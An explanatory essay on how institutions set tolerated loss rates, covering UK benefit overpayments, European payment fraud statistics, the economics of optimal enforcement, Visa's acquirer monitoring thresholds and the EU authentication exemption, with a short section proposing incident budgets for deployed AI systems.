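# How institutions set tolerated loss rates, and whether deployed AI systems can have incident budgets

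## What is a tolerated loss rate, and what would an incident budget for AI be?

A tolerated loss rate is the share of payments, transactions or tasks that an institution accepts losing to fraud or error, whether or not it admits this. Institutions that move large sums generally have one. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions overpaid 3.2% of the £308.6 billion it spent on pensions and welfare in the financial year 2025-26, according to its *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026). Fraud made up about 0.002% of the value of payments in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025).

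Neither rate is zero, and they have different causes. European law requires banks and other payment firms to ask payers for two independent proofs of identity on many electronic payments. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) credits that rule with helping to lower fraud. It reports that card fraud is 17 times higher when the recipient is outside the European Economic Area, where the rule is not binding. The British rate results more from how the benefits are designed. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) explains that Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, relies on claimants to report changes in circumstances, which keeps it cheap to run but lets in more fraud and error.

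The roughly 1,600-fold gap between the two figures exaggerates the difference in performance. The British figure includes honest mistakes by claimants and officials, while the European one covers only fraud that payment firms reported. Large bank transfers also increase the total that the European fraud is divided by, which lowers the rate.

### Measuring losses

A loss rate can be a share of value or a share of count. The benefits department overpaid 21 in every 100 Universal Credit claims in 2025-26, but only 8.5% of the money. European card fraud in 2024 ran the other way, at 0.033% by value and 0.015% by count. One identity covers both cases:

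loss rate by value = loss rate by count × (average loss per bad case ÷ average size of all cases)

For Universal Credit the ratio in brackets is about 0.4, since most overpaid claimants were entitled to part of what they received. For cards it is about 2, since the average fraudulent payment was €76 and the average card payment about €36. The two rates also don't always change together. Between 2024-25 and 2025-26 the share of Pension Credit claims that the department overpaid rose from 28% to 33%, while the rate by value stayed at about 10%. A loss rate is therefore incomplete without the label "by value" or "by count".

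Investigation capacity is the number of cases an institution can check in a period with its staff and money. Targeted Case Review is a programme that rechecks existing Universal Credit claims. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that each agent on the programme completed an average of 1.07 cases a day in 2024-25. The department had 3,100 agents on the work by April 2024, and a contractor had added about 2,600 by January 2025. At that pace, these agents would need well over three years to review all five to six million Universal Credit claims once, and many claimants' circumstances would have changed again by then.

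The hit rate is the share of checked cases that turn out to be wrong. It was 20% in Targeted Case Review in 2024-25, against the 24% the department had expected. A random sample of claims also produced 24%, although targeting is meant to find more errors than random selection. The department points out that the two exercises aren't directly comparable, because the random sample counts any error above 10p as a wrong claim, while the targeted reviews look for larger sums. A hit rate therefore depends on how an institution picks its cases and what it counts as wrong, as well as on how much is wrong.

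A false positive is an honest or correct case that a check flags, stops or penalises. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine learning model to pick out risky requests for early payments of Universal Credit. Its analysis for 2024-25 found that the model referred claimants aged 45 and over, and non-UK nationals, more often than the fraud in those groups warranted. Honest claimants whom the model flags still get the money, but they have to find extra evidence first, and the median delay was one day. Loss rates don't include this extra work and delay, so an institution can lower its losses by imposing more of both on honest people.

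A random audit checks cases chosen by chance. For its 2025-26 figures, the Department for Work and Pensions reviewed 13,043 claims, about 0.05% of those in payment on the benefits it measured that year, according to its *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026). Because the claims were chosen at random, statisticians can use the errors in the sample to estimate errors across the whole caseload and calculate a margin for that estimate. The headline estimate is 3.2%, with a range of 3.0% to 3.5%.

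### Why detected losses fall short of estimated losses

An institution detects a loss only when someone selects the case, examines it and recognises what is wrong. Investigation capacity limits how many cases it can select, and competent fraudsters work to prevent recognition. Detected losses would therefore match true losses only if the institution checked every case and missed nothing. An estimate from a random audit is higher because it also covers losses in cases that nobody selected for investigation.

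Estimated losses can be much larger than detected ones. Reddaway (2024), the National Audit Office's director of fraud and propriety, gave UK figures in *How much fraud and error does government face today?* The welfare department detected £3 billion of an estimated £10 billion in fraud and error in 2023-24. In the other non-tax spending and income that departments measured, they detected £1 billion of an estimated £3 billion. For the parts of government without proper measurement, he could only assume a figure between £3 billion and £28 billion.

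Detected losses also rise and fall with the effort put into finding them. British government bodies detected £1.7 billion of fraud and error outside tax and welfare in 2023-24, 27% more than the year before and the highest annual total so far. The Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Cross-Government Fraud Landscape Report 2022/23 and 2023/24* (2026) treats growing detection as a sign of good work. This is generally reasonable, but much of this increase came from one set of energy support schemes that have since closed, and detected error elsewhere fell by 7%.

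Low detection indicates low fraud only when there is extensive detection work and losses are measured in the riskiest areas, according to the UK Government Counter Fraud Function's *NZ Fraud Evidence Base* (2021), a review of fraud against New Zealand's public sector. The review found that New Zealand had neither across its public sector. Similarly, thirteen European countries reported no direct debit fraud in 2024. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank suggest that many cases may never enter the statistics, because payment firms do not always have to find out whether fraud lay behind a refund made within eight weeks.

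The European 0.002% is therefore closer to a detected rate, and the British 3.2% is an estimated one. But the British figure leaves out £1.1 billion of claims on which reviewers could reach no conclusion, some of which were presumably wrong. It may also overstate fraud, because reviewers can class an overpayment as fraud on suspicion of intent, a much lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require.

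### Targets, trigger thresholds and leftover rates

The loss rate an institution accepts can mean its announced target, the rate above which it faces adverse consequences, or the rate that remains after it has done the checking it can afford. The UK benefits department has a different number for each.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) aims to reduce overpayments to 2.8% by 2028-29. The target refers to overpayments before any money is recovered, which stood at 3.2% in 2025-26. The net loss after recovery was already 2.8% that year. A target carries no automatic consequence, and the status of this one is a little vague. The National Audit Office describes it as an ambition, while a spokesperson said the department was "forecasting" the reduction (Dunton, *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown*). When Parliament's Public Accounts Committee asked for a more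 ambitious target, the department refused (Dunton, 2026, *DWP rejects call for ‘more ambitious’ fraud and error reduction target*).

A trigger threshold is a loss rate above which a fee, penalty, review or loss of permission follows. The department's closest equivalent is its auditor's materiality threshold, historically 1%. If error exceeds that level, the auditor qualifies the accounts, meaning it declines to give them a clean opinion. It has now done so for 38 years in a row, though the most recent qualification excludes the state pension because its error rate is so low. The department faces public criticism but continues to pay benefits. Commercial contracts can have stronger consequences. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company runs its online services, gives the example of a typical service for business customers, which might promise to be available 99.9% of the time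 each quarter, with contractual penalties if it falls short.

Google sets a stricter internal target than the one in the contract, so its engineers have some warning before the penalties start. By contrast, the benefits department's 2.8% target is looser than its auditor's current 1% threshold, so the department could meet its target and still fail the audit.

The leftover rate is the loss rate that remains after an institution has spent a fixed budget on checking, and nobody needs to choose it. Suppose an agency pays a million claims, of which 50,000 are wrong, a loss rate of 5% by count. It has staff for 40,000 checks, and 25% of them find a wrong claim, so it corrects 10,000. The other 40,000 wrong claims go uncorrected, and the leftover rate is 4%. If a minister then announces a target of 2%, the leftover rate stays at 4% until the agency gets more staff, picks its cases better or changes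 the rules that produce the errors.

The National Audit Office has come close to making the leftover rate official. Its head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, considers a rate below 1% unfeasible under the benefits system that Parliament has approved. He is considering raising his threshold to a level that would show whether the department had reduced fraud and error "to the lowest achievable level for the approved resources deployed". He does not think it has done so yet. Although the same document includes the statement "No level of fraud and error is acceptable", a principle few would dispute, the department has paid benefits through 38 years of failed audits and Parliament has kept voting the money. Tolerated loss rates have to be inferred from conduct like this, which does not show that the rates are justified.

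### From error budgets to incident budgets

Software engineers state their tolerance for failure explicitly, as an error budget. A service level objective is the share of requests or time for which a service is meant to work properly, and the error budget is the number of failures the service may have in a period while still meeting that objective. Under an objective of 99.99%, a service that handles 2.5 million requests a day may fail 250 of them. At Google, a team that uses up its budget generally stops releasing new features for a while and works on reliability.

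An incident budget would apply the same idea to an AI system in use. It explicitly sets how many AI incidents of each severity are allowed in a given period, and what happens when the allowance runs out. An AI incident is an event in which using an AI system causes harm or breaks a rule set by its operator. A retailer whose AI agent handles refunds might set a monthly limit of 50 wrong refunds of under £100 and zero disclosures of one customer's data to another. It would withdraw the agent's power to act alone as soon as the agent exceeded either limit.

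The small refunds and the disclosures in that example belong to different severity tiers, which are classes of incident grouped by how much harm they do. Each tier has its own allowance. The budget is a trigger threshold because it comes with a stated consequence. If the retailer only promised that its agent would make fewer mistakes next year, that would be a target. The retailer's leftover rate is the rate of mistakes that get through its current testing and monitoring, and it exists whether or not anyone has written a budget.

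An incident budget may be harder to apply to AI than to web services or benefit payments. A failed web request is usually easy to recognise, and the loss from a wrong benefit payment is a sum of money, some of which the department gets back. An AI incident may go unnoticed, and some of the harm may be impossible to undo. An operator that counts only the incidents it detects can also stay within its budget by looking less hard for them.

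An AI developer, a business that uses its system, an insurer and a regulator would each have reasons to choose a different tolerated rate of incidents, and the people harmed may have no say. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends that each reliability target have an owner who can trade new features against reliability, which in most companies means the product manager. That arrangement suits a firm whose own business suffers when its service fails, but it is less suitable when people outside the firm bear the losses. Bank customers in the European Economic Area, for example, bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024.

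## Why is the cheapest level of fraud above zero when checking costs money?

An institution loses money to fraud and spends money looking for it. More searching reduces the losses, but each additional fraud usually costs more to find than the one before, because sensible investigators start with the most suspicious cases. At some point the next check costs more than it saves. The cheapest level of fraud is the amount that remains at that point, which is above zero unless even the last fraud is worth the cost of finding it.

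Economists first worked this out for crime in general. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that originally appeared in 1968, asked how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders should go unpunished. He added up three costs and looked for the enforcement policy that makes the total smallest:

total loss = net harm from offences + cost of catching and convicting offenders + cost of punishing them

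Hiring more police increases spending on enforcement but reduces the harm from crime, since fewer people offend when conviction is more likely. Becker pointed out that a government could cut offences almost at will by making conviction nearly certain and the penalty larger than the gain. But it might then spend more on police, courts and prisons than the extra crimes they prevented would have cost.

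Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, also a reprint of a slightly older essay, was blunter: society has to give up on complete enforcement because "enforcement is costly". He argued that an agency should expand its work until the marginal return equals the marginal cost, so that the last dollar it spends prevents exactly a dollar of damage. For an institution that checks claims or payments, the rule is to keep checking until:

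loss prevented by one more check, including the fraud it deters = full cost of that check, including the cost to honest people

### A worked example

Suppose an agency receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 2% are bad, and loses $500 on each bad claim it pays. A check costs $50 and always shows whether a claim is bad. The agency ranks the claims by risk and checks them in batches of 20,000. In the first batch, 30% of the claims are bad, compared with 15% in the second and 8% in the third.

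Checking breaks even when 10% of checks find a bad claim ($50 ÷ $500). An average check in the second batch saves $75, more than its $50 cost, but one in the third saves only $40. The agency should therefore stop after 40,000 checks. It will have caught 9,000 of the 20,000 bad claims, and the other 11,000 leave a loss rate of 1.1% by count.

| Claims checked | Leftover rate, by count | Losses on bad claims | Cost of checks | Total | Total if each honest person checked also bears $40 |
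|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | $10.0m | $0 | $10.0m | $10.0m |
| 20,000 | 1.4% | $7.0m | $1.0m | $8.0m | $8.6m |
| 40,000 | 1.1% | $5.5m | $2.0m | $7.5m | $8.7m |
| 60,000 | 0.94% | $4.7m | $3.0m | $7.7m | $9.7m |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | $0 | $50.0m | $50.0m | $89.2m |

Getting to zero would mean spending $50 million to save $10 million.

Now suppose the agency has staff for only 20,000 checks. Its leftover rate is 1.4%, and the next check would save $75 for a cost of $50. Extra capacity would therefore save a net $25 a check, or $500,000 for the whole second batch. The loss rate alone doesn't show whether the agency stopped because further checks would cost more than they saved or because it ran out of staff. If the hit rate among the last cases it checked is well above break-even, the agency is short of capacity.

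A shortage of staff can also be deliberate. Stigler observed that a legislature can adjust an agency's budget more easily than it can rewrite a law, so it can relax a rule it no longer cares much about by funding less enforcement. He thought this flexibility was desirable, but it makes a tolerated loss rate hard to interpret, because a small budget could reflect either a considered judgement or neglect.

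The last column of the table adds the cost of extra work and delay for honest claimants, which the agency doesn't pay. A wrongful accusation can do far more damage than that. If each honest person checked bears a cost of $40, the break-even hit rate (h) is the one that solves:

h × $500 = $50 + (1 − h) × $40

The answer is 16.7%. The second batch, at 15%, is no longer worth doing, and the cheapest leftover rate rises from 1.1% to 1.4%.

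The cheapest level of fraud also depends on how well the agency can rank its claims. If it picked claims at random, every batch would have a hit rate of about 2%, and a $50 check would save $10 on average. The cheapest policy would then be to check nothing and lose the full 2%, unless checks deterred a great deal of fraud. *Optimal Tax Audits Using Predictions* (Caspi, Goldin and colleagues, 2024) derives a general version of this result for tax, in which the value of new information is proportional to how much it explains of the variation in audit benefits between taxpayers. Cheaper checks also make more checking worthwhile. At $30 a check, ignoring the cost to honest people, the break-even hit rate falls to 6% and the third batch becomes worth checking. A loss rate that was the cheapest available ten years ago may therefore be too high today.

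### Why average returns mislead

After 60,000 checks, the agency would have spent $3 million and saved $5.3 million, or $1.77 for every dollar. That overall return hides the loss on the third batch, which saved only 80 cents per dollar. An agency that tried to maximise its average return would run too few checks. It would stop after the first batch, which returns $3 per dollar, because adding the second lowers the average to $2.25, and it would lose the $500,000 that the second batch earns after costs.

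Stigler complained that enforcement agencies justified their budgets with counts of inspections and cases. The US Federal Trade Commission reported that in fiscal 1966 it had inspected 12,625 plants for the labelling of furs and textiles and settled 213 cases, at a cost of about $1.3 million plus overheads. These figures measure how busy its staff were, but can't establish whether the commission should have done more or less. An agency that has to impress its funders with totals also has a reason to pursue many easy cases instead of the few offenders who do the most damage.

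Stigler's other example was counterfeit money. The US Secret Service put the public's losses in fiscal 1967 at about $1.66 million, and he guessed that it spent about half of its $17 million budget on preventing them. Spending five dollars for each dollar lost could still have been worthwhile, because losses might have been many times higher without the effort. Stigler wanted the agency to ask whether spending another dollar on enforcement, net of any fines it brought in, would reduce counterfeiting by a dollar.

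Economists have raised similar doubts about the measures that tax agencies use. Keen and Slemrod discuss the compliance gap, the difference between the tax people legally owe and the tax they pay. They see clear advantages in it over the older practice of comparing an agency's costs with the revenue it collects. But the gap is a total, and it doesn't show how much it would cost to reduce. A country could have a large gap that it can't afford to close, or a small one that a few more auditors would easily reduce.

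### How deterrence changes the answer

The worked example counts only the bad claims that the agency catches. Checks also discourage people from making false claims, so the best level of checking is higher than the example suggests. The third batch loses $10 per check, or $200,000 in all. If those checks deterred 400 false claims of $500, the batch would roughly break even. Deterrence does little to prevent honest mistakes, so it adds less in a programme where most losses come from error.

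In 1972 the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo modelled tax evasion as a gamble. Dhami (2007), in *Why do people pay taxes*, gives the expected return on each pound of evaded tax as:

1 − p − pλ

Evasion is profitable on average if the chance of detection, p, is below 1 ÷ (1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for each pound of tax evaded, on top of the tax itself. If the penalty equals the tax evaded, the authorities would have to detect half of all evasion to make it unprofitable.

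The agency in the example catches 45% of bad claims with its 40,000 checks. If it only refuses to pay the claims it catches, a person who submits a false claim for $500 gains $275 on average. A penalty of about $611 for each false claim caught would remove that gain.

Becker noticed that if offenders respond only to the expected penalty, a government can save money by catching very few people and punishing them extremely harshly. Stigler replied that harsh penalties for small offences remove the reason to avoid large ones, because a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Innocent people would also suffer more from each wrongful conviction. Becker cited evidence on seven serious crimes in the United States, which suggested that the likelihood of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of the punishment. Institutions therefore can't simply replace checks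 with larger fines.

The simple model also predicts far too much dishonesty. Dhami calculates that, at the audit and penalty rates seen in practice, the expected return on evasion is between 91% and 98.5%, so every taxpayer should hide some income. Only about 30% do. Conscience may explain part of the difference, and opportunity probably explains some too, since a salaried lecturer finds it much harder to hide income than a self-employed person does. An institution can't calculate the deterrent effect of its checks from a formula, so it would have to vary the amount of checking and see how people respond.

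Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009), in *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, included both conscience and deterrence in a model of insurance fraud, calibrated with car insurance claims from a large European insurer. They concluded that the insurer should investigate some claims even though the investigation costs more than it is likely to recover. The insurer has to commit to this policy, because once the claims have arrived it can save money by skipping the unprofitable investigations, and the deterrent disappears if customers come to expect that.

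Deterrence also makes the hit rate harder to interpret. In this model, fraud stops completely once the chance of detection is high enough. The investigators would then find nothing, and a manager who looked only at their hit rate might close the unit. Deterrence also means the cheapest level of fraud can be zero, at least in theory, if checks are cheap enough or penalties heavy enough to deter everyone.

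### Why fraudsters respond to predictable rules

Suppose the agency checks every claim above $600 and none below it. Fraudsters who work this out will claim $590. The agency will then find fraud in a smaller share of the claims it checks, which looks like success, while losses grow among the claims it doesn't check.

Dionne and colleagues found that an insurer can still use a fixed rule, as long as claimants can't see or control the warning signs it relies on. In their model, the insurer scores each claim for suspicion and investigates every one above a threshold. Claimants can't predict the outcome, so the investigations look random to them. This is an argument for keeping the details of a fraud model secret, but secrecy also makes it harder for honest people to challenge how an institution selected them.

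Ratto and Vergé (2002), in *Optimal Audit Policy and Heterogenous Agents*, modelled an authority with a limited audit budget and two groups of people, one of which has to spend money to set up a fraud while the other can cheat for nothing. With very few audits available, the authority does best to audit both groups at the same rate. With somewhat more, it should usually concentrate on the people for whom cheating is costly, because a modest risk of detection is enough to stop them completely. Those who can cheat for nothing are then less likely to be audited. This policy minimises total fraud, but an authority might struggle to defend it in public.

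Random checks offer some protection against both problems. In the worked example, 1,000 random checks would cost $50,000 and save only about $10,000. For the net cost of about $40,000, the agency gets an estimate of its true loss rate and learns whether fraud has moved into claims it scores as safe. Fraudsters also face some risk on every type of claim. Without some random checks, the agency would struggle to know the hit rates on which the calculation depends.

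### When the buyer cannot check

Some customers can't tell whether a seller has cheated them even after they have paid. A driver whose car runs well after a repair may never learn that it didn't need the new part. Economists call such services credence goods, a term from Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). The seller is an expert who both diagnoses the problem and profits from fixing it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) describes the common worries of paying for work the expert never did and receiving unnecessary treatment.

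A customer can check a diagnosis by getting a second opinion, but that takes time and money, so the marginal rule applies here too. Few people would pay $100 for a second opinion to avoid a small chance of wasting $150.

*Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (1997) shows that these markets can still be honest when customers can work out a seller's incentives from things they can observe, such as prices. A garage that earns the same profit from a cheap repair as from an expensive one has little reason to recommend the wrong one. Changing incentives this way can prevent fraud that would be too expensive to find case by case. An institution that considers only how many checks to buy may therefore overestimate the cheapest achievable loss rate.

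### Is fraud a policy choice?

In 2022, Patrick McKenzie brought these ideas to a much wider audience with *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*. McKenzie, who writes about finance and used to work at the payments company Stripe, asks readers to imagine that an online business has hired them as its director of fraud. A director who aimed for zero fraud would be as misguided as a marketing director who aimed to spend nothing on marketing. The measures that stop fraudsters also put off customers. A shop that insisted on shaking every buyer's hand would stop most international fraud gangs but also lose most of its buyers. Even one extra box on a payment form tends to reduce sales.

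He adds that businesses with high profit margins tolerate more fraud, and arithmetic supports him. Suppose a shop sells an $80 item with a 90% margin. An honest order earns it $72, and a fraudulent one costs it $8 in goods. It gains on average by accepting any order with less than a 90% chance of being fraudulent. With a 10% margin, it should refuse any order with more than a 10% chance. Ignoring fees and penalties, the break-even risk of fraud equals the profit margin. A software company with high margins can therefore accept riskier orders than a shop selling phones at low margins.

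McKenzie concludes that the level of fraud is a policy choice, and he extends the argument to taxes and benefits. In a later commentary, *Fraud levels are a policy choice*, he applies it to the Paycheck Protection Program, the US government's pandemic aid program for small businesses. He believes lawmakers knowingly accepted a lot of fraud, and were right to, because businesses needed money in the first week and identity checks might have taken twelve weeks to build. He concedes that few members of Congress would say so publicly, and that some guests on his podcast would strongly disagree with his view of benefit fraud.

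The marginal rule supports part of this, since checking causes delay, and delay was very harmful in March 2020. But the rule is not evidence that anyone weighed that harm against the likely fraud. A careless agency could later use the same argument to defend almost any loss rate. "Policy choice" also suggests more control than institutions have. They choose whom to check and how much, but the loss rate depends on how fraudsters respond.

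Some people accept the arithmetic but reject the slogan. They say the best amount of fraud is still zero, but there is a limit to how much is worth spending on prevention. The distinction can affect how the agency handles fraud. In the worked example, the agency lets 11,000 bad claims through because finding them costs too much, not because anyone has permission to make them. If a clerk notices one by accident, the agency should stop it. A manager who treated 1.1% as an allowance might tell the clerk not to bother.

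### Whose costs and whose savings?

So far the example has treated $500 saved by the agency as $500 gained. That is right for the agency's accounts, but for society as a whole the money is a transfer from the claimant to the agency. The staff time spent on the check is a real cost, because the staff could have done other work. Slemrod and Yitzhaki, in *The Optimal Size of a Tax Collection Agency*, give a numerical example in which a naive comparison of costs and benefits leads a government to put far too many resources into tax collection.

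The size of the correction depends on how much more society values a dollar held by the government than a dollar held by the claimant. If the difference is only 20 cents, an average check in the first batch yields a social gain of $30 and costs $50, so even that batch is worth doing only if it deters enough fraud. Caspi and colleagues include the same consideration in their rule for tax audits. They count the money an audit takes from a taxpayer as a loss to that person, and give the loss more weight if the person is poor.

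Economists disagree about whether a fraudster's gain should count at all. Becker subtracted offenders' gains from the harm they caused to get net harm, while Stigler doubted that society places any positive value on those gains. Becker also gave a reason to treat the amount stolen as a fair first measure of social cost. If fraud is a competitive business, fraudsters will spend time and equipment worth roughly as much as they steal, and those resources are wasted. This strengthens the case for deterrence in particular, because discouraging a fraud prevents that waste, while recovering the money afterward does not.

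The marginal rule also goes wrong when the party that chooses the loss rate doesn't bear the loss. This is less of a problem with stolen credit cards in the United States. McKenzie explains that the cardholder is liable for at most $50, which banks almost always waive. The bank usually recovers the money from the merchant's payment processor, which recovers it from the merchant. The merchant decides how carefully to check orders and pays for most of the mistakes, so its interests are fairly well aligned with the rule.

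Bank transfers in Europe are different because customers bear most of the fraud losses. A bank that bears 15% of a $500 loss loses only $75. If a check costs $50, the bank's break-even hit rate is 67%, so it wouldn't run even the first batch of checks in the example. McKenzie accepts there is room for regulation where firms can "spend other people's risk budgets" in this way.

The opposite problem arises when an institution ignores the costs that its checks impose on honest people. It will then use a break-even rate of 10% when the right one is 16.7%, and check too much. Stigler thought the state should in principle reimburse people it charges and then acquits. The same remedy would work here, because an agency that had to pay $40 to every honest claimant it checked would have its own reason to stop after the first batch. Similarly, a bank that had to refund its customers in full would bear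 the whole $500 loss, and its break-even rate would fall from 67% to 10%.

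## How do card networks and payment regulators set fraud limits?

Four kinds of business handle a card payment. The merchant makes the sale. The issuer is the bank that gave the customer the card. The acquirer is the bank or processor that collects card payments for the merchant. A network such as Visa or Mastercard connects issuers to acquirers and writes the rules both must follow.

The merchant receives the price of the purchase minus fees. A large part of those fees is interchange, which the acquirer pays to the issuer and recovers from the merchant. Interchange is usually a percentage of the sale plus a fixed amount, and it varies with the risk of the sale and the merchant's fraud controls (Dautner, 2026, *Visa, Mastercard fend off fee foes*). Merchants therefore pay something towards fraud even on honest sales.

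When a cardholder denies making a purchase, the issuer can file a dispute, also called a chargeback, which usually passes the loss to the merchant. If the merchant asked the issuer to verify the customer's identity at checkout, network rules generally leave the loss with the issuer.

In Europe, cardholders bore 38% of the losses from card fraud in 2024, and payment firms and others bore the rest. The split varied widely between countries. Payment firms bore more than 80% in Ireland, while cardholders often bore more than 70% in countries such as Slovakia and Hungary. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank suggest that countries may interpret "gross negligence" differently, and a grossly negligent customer can lose the right to a refund.

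### How Visa measures fraud and disputes

In 2025 Visa merged its separate fraud and dispute programmes into the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program. The main limits apply to card-not-present payments, which are mostly online sales. Visa calculates this ratio every month:

ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled transactions

A fraud report is an issuer's notice that a payment was fraudulent. A dispute can concern fraud or something else, such as goods that never arrived. The ratio uses counts, so a $5 fraud weighs as much as a $5,000 one. A fraudulent payment that the issuer both reports and disputes counts twice.

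Visa classes a merchant as excessive if its ratio reaches the limit and it has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month. On 1 April 2026 the limit fell from 220 to 150 basis points in the United States, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region. It was already 150 in Latin America and the Caribbean. The limit remains 220 in Visa's region for central and eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where the minimum is 150 cases worth at least $75,000 in total.

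Suppose an American online shop settles 200,000 Visa payments in a month. Issuers report 1,400 of them as fraud and also dispute 1,000 of those. Customers dispute another 700 payments for other reasons. The shop's ratio is:

(1,400 + 1,000 + 700) ÷ 200,000 = 1.55%, or 155 basis points

The shop's rate of 155 basis points would have been within the limit in March 2026 but over it in April. Only 2,100 separate payments went wrong, which is 105 basis points. The other 50 come from counting some payments twice.

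The payment processor Checkout.com describes the fees in *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*. A merchant that exceeds its limit for the first time in 12 months gets a grace period. After that, Visa charges $8 for each fraud report or dispute, although in Europe and Asia-Pacific it waives this fee for some disputes that already incur another fee. For the shop in the example, the bill could reach $24,800 a month, or about 12 cents per settled payment. A shop selling $80 items at a high margin could absorb that cost, but one selling $5 items at a low margin probably couldn't.

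The fee also starts abruptly. With 2,999 cases instead of 3,100, the shop would be just below 150 basis points and owe nothing, so avoiding those 101 cases would save about $245 each, more than many online orders are worth. Visa doesn't count disputes that merchants settle through its early-resolution service, so a shop near the limit can have good reason to refund customers it believes are lying.

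The 1,500-case minimum makes the limit much looser for small merchants. A merchant with 10,000 payments a month would reach 1,500 cases only at a ratio of 15%. The limit of 150 basis points applies in full only to merchants with at least 100,000 payments a month. A small merchant can therefore have a ratio far above 150 basis points without exceeding its own limit, although its cases still count towards its acquirer's total.

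Visa has a separate limit for enumeration, in which criminals try large numbers of card details to find ones that work. A merchant exceeds the limit when Visa identifies at least 300,000 such attempts in a month and they make up at least 20% of the merchant's authorisation requests. The count includes attempts that issuers declined, so a merchant can exceed it without anyone losing money.

### Why acquirers police merchants

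Visa also applies the ratio to all the payments an acquirer handles. Visa classes an acquirer as "above standard" from 50 basis points and "excessive" from 70, again with a minimum of 1,500 cases in most regions. The fee is $4 per case in the lower band and $8 in the upper.

Suppose an acquirer handles 10 million card-not-present payments a month and has 48,000 cases, a ratio of 48 basis points. It then signs up the shop from the example, which accounts for 2% of the acquirer's new payment total but 6% of its cases. The acquirer now has 51,100 cases in 10.2 million payments, or 50.1 basis points, which puts it above standard.

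If an acquirer's ordinary merchants average 20 basis points and its risky ones average 140, the acquirer reaches its own limit of 50 when the risky ones make up a quarter of its payments. It therefore has a strong reason to charge the risky merchants more, require better fraud controls or drop some of them, even though every merchant is within the merchant limit of 150.

The acquirer is in a good position to do so, because it chooses which merchants to sign and sees their sales. But it may not distinguish carefully between a merchant that tolerates fraud and an honest one in a business with many disputes. If dropping a small merchant is cheaper than investigating it, the acquirer will probably drop it, and the merchant's loss won't appear in Visa's ratio.

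How Visa treats a merchant also depends on the other merchants its acquirer serves. Visa applies the merchant limit only when the acquirer is below both of its own bands. According to Checkout.com, once an acquirer is classed as excessive, the $8 fee applies to merchants with ratios of 50 basis points or more. A shop at 60 basis points could incur fees because of its acquirer's other customers.

### Why 150 basis points?

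Visa's public overview of the programme gives the limits and general aims, such as deterring fraud and reducing friction for customers. It doesn't explain why the merchant limit is 150 basis points, or estimate how much fraud the limit prevents or how much compliance costs.

The programme's history suggests that its limits were partly negotiated. According to Checkout.com, Visa revised the programme as payment firms and merchants gave feedback. Visa originally counted fraud reports and non-fraud disputes, then added fraud disputes, which introduced the double counting. To compensate, it raised the limits and reduced the fees. It also raised the minimum number of cases from 1,000 to 1,500 and delayed the stricter merchant limit by three months.

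A single limit can't be the cheapest rate for every merchant, since the marginal rule gives a higher rate to a software company than to a phone shop. There is still a reason for a common limit, because merchants that considered only their own profits would ignore the costs they impose on others. Issuers have to handle disputes that a careless merchant causes, and cardholders who suffer fraud at one shop may become reluctant to use their cards at others. Visa would have to estimate these costs to show that 150 basis points is the right limit.

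Mastercard has used separate programmes for disputes and fraud. Under its 2025 rules, a merchant entered the dispute programme if it had at least 100 chargebacks in a month and they equalled at least 1.5% of the previous month's transactions. A higher tier began at 300 chargebacks and 3%. Fines started at $1,000 a month and grew the longer a merchant remained in the programme. The 1.5% threshold was the same as Visa's current one, but Mastercard's minimum monthly count was far lower, so its dispute limit applied to much smaller merchants.

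### Europe's fraud-rate exemption

The closest thing to an error budget in payments is a European rule about when firms can skip a security check. The two proofs of identity that European law requires for many electronic payments, known as strong customer authentication, also interrupt honest customers. A payment firm with little fraud may therefore omit them on low-risk remote payments. EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, has the details in Articles 18 to 20 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389. The size of the payments that can skip the check depends on the firm's own fraud rate:

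| Largest payment that can skip the check | Highest fraud rate allowed, cards | Highest fraud rate allowed, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Besides keeping its fraud rate low, the firm has to score the risk of each payment in real time, and it can't use the exemption if it finds signs such as malware, unusual spending or an abnormal location.

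The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type, both measured over 90 days. It includes fraud even if the firm later recovered the money, so better recovery doesn't lower the rate. Auditors have to check the calculation.

Suppose a firm handles €1 billion of remote card payments per quarter and uses the exemption from authentication for payments up to €250. The fraud limit for this exemption is 0.06%, so the firm can have up to €600,000 of fraud per quarter. If it has €700,000, or 0.07%, it must immediately tell its regulator and explain how it will bring the rate down. If the rate is still 0.07% in the next quarter, the firm must start authenticating payments between €100 and €250. It can continue to skip authentication for smaller payments, because their limit is 0.13%. It can use the exemption for the larger payments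 again after its rate has been at or below 0.06% for one quarter and it has given the regulator evidence of this.

The rule therefore has a measured allowance, a fixed period and a consequence, like an error budget. The consequence is well chosen because the firm loses permission to do something that may have caused the excess fraud. By contrast, a profitable merchant can treat Visa's fee as a cost of doing business.

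But under the European rule, a firm loses the exemption only after exceeding its limit for two consecutive quarters. A firm that exceeded the limit every other quarter could keep the exemption indefinitely, as long as it reported each breach.

The rate also covers all remote payments, including those the firm authenticated. Suppose a firm authenticates 80% of its card payments by value and has a fraud rate of 0.04% on them. It could have a rate of 0.14% on the other 20% and still average 0.06%. This gives the firm some freedom to choose where to accept fraud, but customers whose payments aren't authenticated may face a much higher risk than the average.

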